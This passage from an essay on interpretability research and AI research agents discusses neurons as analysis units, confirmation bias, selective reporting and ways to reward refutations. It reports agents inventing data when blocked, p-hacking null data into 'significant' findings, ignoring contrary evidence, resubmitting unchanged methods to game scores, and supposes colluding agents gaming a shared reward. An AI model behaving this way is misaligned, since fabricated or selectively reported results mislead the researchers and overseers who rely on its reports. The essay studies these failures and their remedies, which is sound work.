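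Cammarata decided to go back to the old examples. He had also helped write the 2021 paper that first described recursive generalization, in a subsection that he says people forgot. He says he trained the new image models himself. None of the accounts credits an agent with suggesting that the field had misread its main example, or that neurons might be good units after all.

It is harder to say whether more labor would have led to the correction sooner. The idea of recursive generalization was delayed five years, partly because Cammarata hadn't watched neurons grow during training, which has since become easier. Agents could probably have shortened that delay. But checking whether any later neuron reads one combination in one circuit is a fairly small job, and InceptionV1 was the network that early interpretability researchers studied most closely. The example stood for six years after publication,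 probably because few people had a reason to doubt it.

Agents did more of the work in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. They identified three ways neurons could have turned out to be bad units. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might respond strongly to too many different things for a short description to cover, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

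To find out how much weak activations matter, the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each run. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. Bushnaq's warning about SAEs applies here too, because a small percentage rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in effective training compute.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They found that most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

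Research agents wrote descriptions of the neurons by running experiments on them, and other tests checked the descriptions:

- A judge model used the description to tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts, with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired. The figure applies to strong activations.
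- The descriptions were good enough to guide the writing of texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last two are much better evidence than a label score, because random texts are easy to tell apart from relevant ones. Even 95% accuracy can mislead if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose one passage in 100 strongly activates it, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that do and 5% of those that don't. Then only 16% of the passages the judge flags would strongly activate the neuron.

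Agents can now describe large numbers of neurons and test the descriptions by intervening on the network. Researchers chose the neuron as the unit before the agents started, as they chose SAE latents and attention heads in the earlier studies.

### Criticism and outside tests

One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026).

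Other researchers were much less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. He estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal computation. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. He also thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

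Potts's criticism is weaker against the companion paper, which came out a few weeks later and included measurements. Hilton's figure and an audit's finding that 90% of neuron poles have one main job could both be roughly right, though they seem to conflict, because knowing what each neuron responds to is different from knowing how the neurons produce an answer together. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, not counting larger groups or other layers. Cammarata concedes that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

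The companion paper also covers only neurons in MLP layers, so it can't show whether an attention head is a good unit. Goodfire researchers are now defending two different units for the same MLP layers, since VPD splits those layers' weights into subcomponents that needn't correspond to single neurons.

The best test from outside Goodfire so far comes from two researchers at Anthropic, one of whom did the work in the company's fellows program. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron in an MLP layer always adds a multiple of the same vector to the network's running total:

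$$\text{contribution} = a\,w$$

The vector $w$ is fixed, and only the activation $a$ changes with the input. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when the model recalls the password cracker John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its contribution is the same both times. An existing automatic label described when the neuron was active and didn't mention John, so it left out what the two cases have in common.

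Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

These results support Cammarata's view that looking only at what activates a neuron makes it seem messier than it is. They don't replicate his 90% figure, because they measure something else. The "John" neuron could still badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether a model's computation involved password cracking, even though the neuron contributes only one thing.

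In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tried neurons on safety tasks, picking them with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering the model with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, without needing a dictionary or labeled data. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

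In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) praises the research but points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether its methods work on the labs' unpublished architectures. The user also recalls that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behavior in situations a model hasn't met before. This raises a question about all of these tests, since a description can predict a neuron's activity very well on ordinary text and still be wrong about those situations. Agents could search for such failures by writing unusual prompts, as Gemini did for the reasoning latents, but only if someone asks them to look beyond the text on which the descriptions already work.

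## Whether researchers and AI agents are rewarded for refutations

Agents will test a neuron's description on unusual text only if someone asks them to, and people tend to ask for work that brings them rewards. Agents could therefore spend most of their effort on new explanations, even where refutations would be more useful. The incentive to favor explanations could come from how developers train and prompt agents, what journals and laboratories reward, or what customers pay for.

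### Whether agents look for evidence against their own ideas

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8-10-12 gets a yes, but that triple fits both rules. If they try 1-5-20, they also get a yes, which shows that their guess is wrong.

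Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a similar task with up to 45 turns. For every 100 tests that fitted their current guess, the models that reasoned before answering made between 14 and 66 that broke it. Models that made a larger share of tests that broke their guess found the rule more often. The researchers also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. Under one, the model has to make each triple the opposite of the last in some respect. Under the other, it has to work out the hidden rule and its complement together.

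| Average share of games in which the model found the rule | Reasoning first (six models) | Answering directly (five models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 42% | 19% |
| "Opposites" prompt | 55% | 25% |
| "Two rules" prompt | 57% | 13% |

Changing the instructions helped the reasoning models a good deal. These models are now old (the best was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 73% with the ordinary prompt), so the rates probably understate what current models can do.

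The right test also depends on the mistake. Only text that doesn't fit a latent's label can show that the label is too narrow. If the label is too broad, text that fits it is the better test, because the latent will sometimes fail to activate on that text. An agent that tests only text that fits its proposed label is therefore not always showing bias.

A larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), examined how agents use the evidence they obtain. It ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In 68% of the analyzed runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. Only 26% contained a case where contrary evidence led the agent to revise a belief. Some tasks were routine procedures that gave agents little reason to revise their beliefs, but agents still ignored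 evidence in 60% of runs on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. A language model classified the runs, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Agents sometimes ignore evidence in favor of an answer they already had. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested agents on biology questions with the original data and with altered copies in which the evidence was missing or reversed. In one run, the agent found that the gene it needed wasn't in the dataset and named it anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark marked this correct. Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. They passed all three checks only 41% of the time: answering correctly, reacting when the evidence was missing, and following it when it was reversed.

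When Zhang and Li hid the gene names, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. In interpretability, Claude could similarly reproduce the Mary and John circuit from its training data. As an easy precaution, researchers could rename the model and shuffle the numbering of its attention heads, then see whether the agent's conclusions change.

### What agents report

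Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time, the lowest rate of the four. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate was 98%. A single test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Running 15 independent tests on noise and reporting the best would give one 54% of the time, and running 41 would give one 88% of the time.

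The prompt practically asked for this, but a less direct prompt can have the same effect. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told each agent only that it held a certain belief, for example that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Their results were nearly identical in the first round, but moved apart as they tried more models, and further apart when they chose which one to report. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

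*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found a smaller effect. It prompted two coding agents to prefer the defensible result that best matched the hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed, although one agent's written verdicts reversed. How much the agents searched may explain some of the difference, since Miao's agents had 100 results to choose from. If so, using agents to produce many results makes selective reporting more severe as well as easier.

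Miao and colleagues also gave some agents skeptical beliefs, and those agents reported smaller effects, so the evidence doesn't show a fixed preference for explanations. An agent told that SAEs don't work would probably find evidence for that too. Rewarding refutations would produce more of them, and some would be as selective with evidence as the explanations they dispute.

Interpretability agents have shown the same habits. Goodfire reports that its own agents have a bias toward optimism. One called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". Others invented data when a bug blocked them, or accepted 100% accuracy that came from an error. The company expects better models to fix much of this, but it also gives a reason the problem may last. Research agents have no equivalent of software's pass-or-fail tests for deciding when to accept a null result and stop.

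### What agents can do when they have a score

Agents can be very good at research when their results are scored. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes work at Anthropic in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the score and tried again.

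On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents maximized the geometric mean of this quantity over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 53%. The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and it kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

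For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But the gains also appeared on the hidden benchmark and in larger models, so luck can't explain most of them.

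The agents' success depended heavily on the quality of the score. When they optimized a single benchmark, the results didn't generalize. Chen and colleagues also say that the agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark. Most criticism of interpretability's basic units concerns failures of this kind.

The agents also tended to use the methods the literature favored. For flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique. When a judge model rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. So agents can propose less conventional methods when novelty is required, though here the more novel method did worse in a separate audit.

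### Why a score for finding flaws is hard to write

Programming contests offer a nearly ideal way to score refutations. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 subtly wrong programs from the contest site Codeforces and asked models for an input on which each would fail. A script runs the wrong program and a correct one on that input and compares the outputs, so nobody has to judge whether the refutation is genuine. The best models of early 2025 found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of the programs, though they could solve almost half of the problems themselves. The method of checking is still useful, although that figure is out of date.

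Some contestants seem to have gamed even this score. Codeforces gives extra points for breaking another contestant's program, and 21 of the submissions that Sinha and colleagues examined contained a deliberate bug that made the program fail only on one unlikely number. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the bugs were planted so that other contestants could collect the extra points, and they removed these submissions from the benchmark. Two agents with a shared reward could do something similar, with one writing flawed explanations for the other to refute.

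Interpretability has no correct program to compare with. Agents could easily earn a reward for finding exceptions to labels, since almost every short label has some. A reward for finding planted flaws would teach agents to find the kinds of flaw that people already know how to plant. If a judge decided the reward, agents would learn what persuades the judge.

Another difficulty is that a successful refutation can support the interesting claim. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who thought that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. The system tries to refute the null hypothesis, such as "this gene has no effect on that protein", so a refutation supports the claim that the gene does have an effect.

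One agent designs a test and another runs it to get a p-value, which the system converts into a measure of evidence called an e-value:

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

POPPER multiplies the e-values and rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate that the user will accept. In one example, the first test gave p = 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third gave no p-value, and after the fourth the product was 30.78, above the threshold of 10 for $\alpha$ = 0.1. In a comparison with nine biologists and bioinformaticians, POPPER was about as accurate as they were and 9.7 times faster.

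To use such a system to refute a label, the label would have to be the null hypothesis. A label like "active on file-handling code" doesn't specify how often or how strongly the feature is active, so nobody can calculate a p-value from it until someone makes it more precise. The agent could then refute the added details without refuting the original claim. POPPER has the reverse problem, because irrelevant tests can wrongly support its main hypothesis. It uses a checker to discard those tests, and without the checker its false-alarm rate on one dataset rose from 8% to 34%.

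Even if agents earn one point for each confirmed flaw and the count is accurate, the score could direct them to the wrong work. With illustrative numbers, suppose checking a label takes an hour and finds a mistake 40% of the time, while trying to show that directions are the wrong unit takes 1,000 hours and succeeds 5% of the time. Checking labels then earns 0.4 points an hour and testing the unit earns 0.00005, so a flaw in the unit would have to be worth 8,000 points to earn as much per hour. Whoever sets that value would need to know roughly how much a wrong unit matters before anyone has shown that it is wrong.

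### Journals and laboratories

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning conferences have no robust process for correcting misleading or wrong papers after accepting them. They propose a conference track for refutations and critiques, to give such work a reputable place to appear.

Interpretability seems to do better than this complaint suggests, since researchers soon published many serious problems with SAEs, including some in their own work. But these were mostly striking findings about a popular method. Researchers can rarely get a paper out of a check that finds nothing wrong, or out of a single false label. Cammarata's attack on the field's standard example got a great deal of attention, but it also offered a replacement for the view it attacked. A refutation without a replacement would probably attract less interest.

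### What customers pay for

Goodfire sells automated interpretability through an agent platform called Silico. The platform began as an internal tool and now costs $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that interviewed Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. A subscription includes enough credit for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 each. Balsam says Goodfire isn't making significant money at this price. The company's research engagements with large customers can cost more than a million dollars.

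Goodfire sells its platform as "AIs that can debug other AIs". The company promises to show when a model's predictions rest on spurious correlations or quirks of the dataset rather than real understanding. That is a kind of refutation, but it targets the customer's model and relies on the decomposition being sound. In *Understand and debug your AI model*, Goodfire also advertises measured improvements, such as 58% fewer hallucinations in a language model.

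Buyers mostly seem to want fixes, and they may see both explanations and refutations as ways to get them. A control experiment uses a credit that could go to the next attempt at a fix. It would be hard to persuade a customer with ten experiments a week to train three random baselines alongside every dictionary, as Korznikov and colleagues recommend.

The best counterargument is that a customer whose fix fails has a strong reason to find out why. Balsam describes a question about who should drive home when one person has had four drinks and everyone else has had eight. Models consistently and wrongly choose the person who has had four. A Goodfire researcher traced the error to a neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks, and strengthening it corrected the answer without side effects. If the explanation had been badly wrong, the fix would probably have failed and the customer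 would have known immediately, whereas academic papers are seldom tested so quickly.

Customers also have no stake in any particular unit of analysis. Balsam rejects the view that a model is a collection of separate one-dimensional features. He expects researchers to use groups of directions for some parts of a network and parameter decomposition for others. A company that sells fixes can switch units whenever another kind works better, which may be harder for a researcher whose reputation depends on one kind.

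But a working fix is weak evidence that the unit is right, since many incompatible explanations can predict that the same intervention will work. The argument also doesn't help a buyer who wants to know that a model has no hidden goal, because that buyer has nothing to fix and may not learn of a mistake until the model does harm. Customers also have little reason to publish what went wrong inside a private model, so each may have to rediscover the same flaw.

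### Remedies

Preregistration is the most familiar remedy, and agents can do it with almost no extra work. In the Anthropic study, each agent wrote a short paper about its method before training, and the system froze the text so that the agent couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. A monitor rejected any method whose code didn't match its paper. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

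A registered plan is also less convincing when the model is public, because an agent can run the experiment privately before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration can't protect research that uses language models, and proposes registering the analysis for the next model instead. Interpretability researchers could likewise register predictions about a model that nobody outside its developer can inspect yet. Mayner's test of grouping methods shows that a preregistered prediction can fail and still be worth publishing.

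Researchers can also use the fact that agents are programs. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun an agent many times on parts of its data to see whether it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks good. The correction follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \lambda\,p, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{agent picks this analysis} \mid \text{result looks as good})}{\Pr(\text{agent picks this analysis})}$$

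In a reanalysis of the immigration data, one agent tried to restrain its own search but still had a $\lambda$ of 2.42, which corrects a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.07. In simulations, the correction brought false positives down to nearly 5%. The correction would work for claims about latents as well as claims about welfare, but it adjusts only for selection. If every rerun uses the same flawed dictionary, the corrected p-value will be just as misleading as the original about what the network does.

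Rewarding agents only for confirmed counterexamples makes most sense for labels, where a second agent can check each counterexample on new text. The reward scheme would need a penalty for false alarms, or agents would flag everything. It is harder to apply to claims about units, because nobody has agreed on what would count as confirmation.

Another option is to have one agent propose explanations and another try to refute them. Goodfire already uses critic agents this way, and MechEvalAgent does it for whole projects. The critic needs to see more than the final report. In Miao's study, AI reviewers found no major error in 86% of the reports, even though reports on the same question often contradicted each other. Human experts passed 78% of a sample. Each analysis was defensible on its own, and nothing in the text showed that it had been selected.

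*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could detect when an AI system had tried several methods and reported only the best. The model caught 32% of cases from the paper alone and 67% with logs and code, with about the same rate of false alarms. Giving a critic access to these records would therefore probably improve detection more than making the critic more capable.

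Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that arranging agents differently will help much. In their analysis, the software around the model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But they compared just two general-purpose setups, and neither assigned an agent to refute anything. The results from Wason's task suggest that instructions aimed at refutation can help, at least with models that reason before answering. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) extends this approach with a protocol that requires an agent to state how likely it thinks each hypothesis is and revise that estimate after every test.

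Finally, agents could publish every failed attempt. They have no career to protect, and writing up a null result takes them almost no effort. There is a little evidence that this would help other agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where their agents posted all their results, the agents closed 17% of the gap on flattery instead of 23%, though the researchers tried each condition only once. People would benefit less, because they couldn't read all the reports.

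### Whether people would notice

All of these remedies eventually need someone to decide which refutations to believe. Goodfire says that human validation is becoming the bottleneck as agents' results pile up. Miao's agent finished an analysis every 15 minutes, and at that rate it could produce 96 a day. Human reviewers in Bai's study needed 2.2 hours per project. If each analysis took as long to check, one day's output would take 211 hours. Reviewers also disagree. When Miao's experts judged the same analyses, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

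Agents can do some of the checking, but they tend to judge their own work leniently. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 attempts by agents at open research problems and found that the agents often accepted limited checks of their work despite evidence that something was wrong.

Nobody knows how many flaws the human reviewers miss. A 2025 proposal was to measure this by giving AI safety researchers faulty research, or a faulty model, without telling them what was wrong. If they missed fairly simple flaws, there would be little reason to trust them to find subtle ones. The proposer has since shelved the idea and thinks the original design mostly wouldn't work, though a similar one might.

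A workable version would plant flaws in some reports, leave others sound, and count false alarms as well as catches. It could also give a rough estimate of how many flaws reviewers miss in real work. If they caught 12 of 20 planted flaws (60%) and found 30 that nobody had planted, there would be about 50 unplanted flaws in total, so they would have missed about 20. This assumes real flaws are as easy to spot as planted ones, which is doubtful for the flaws that matter most.

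The error planted to test reviewers could even be a wrong choice of unit. An agent could train an SAE on artificial data that contains a curved feature, then write a tidy report on the latents. The reviewers would pass only if they noticed that several accurately labeled latents were pieces of a single curve.
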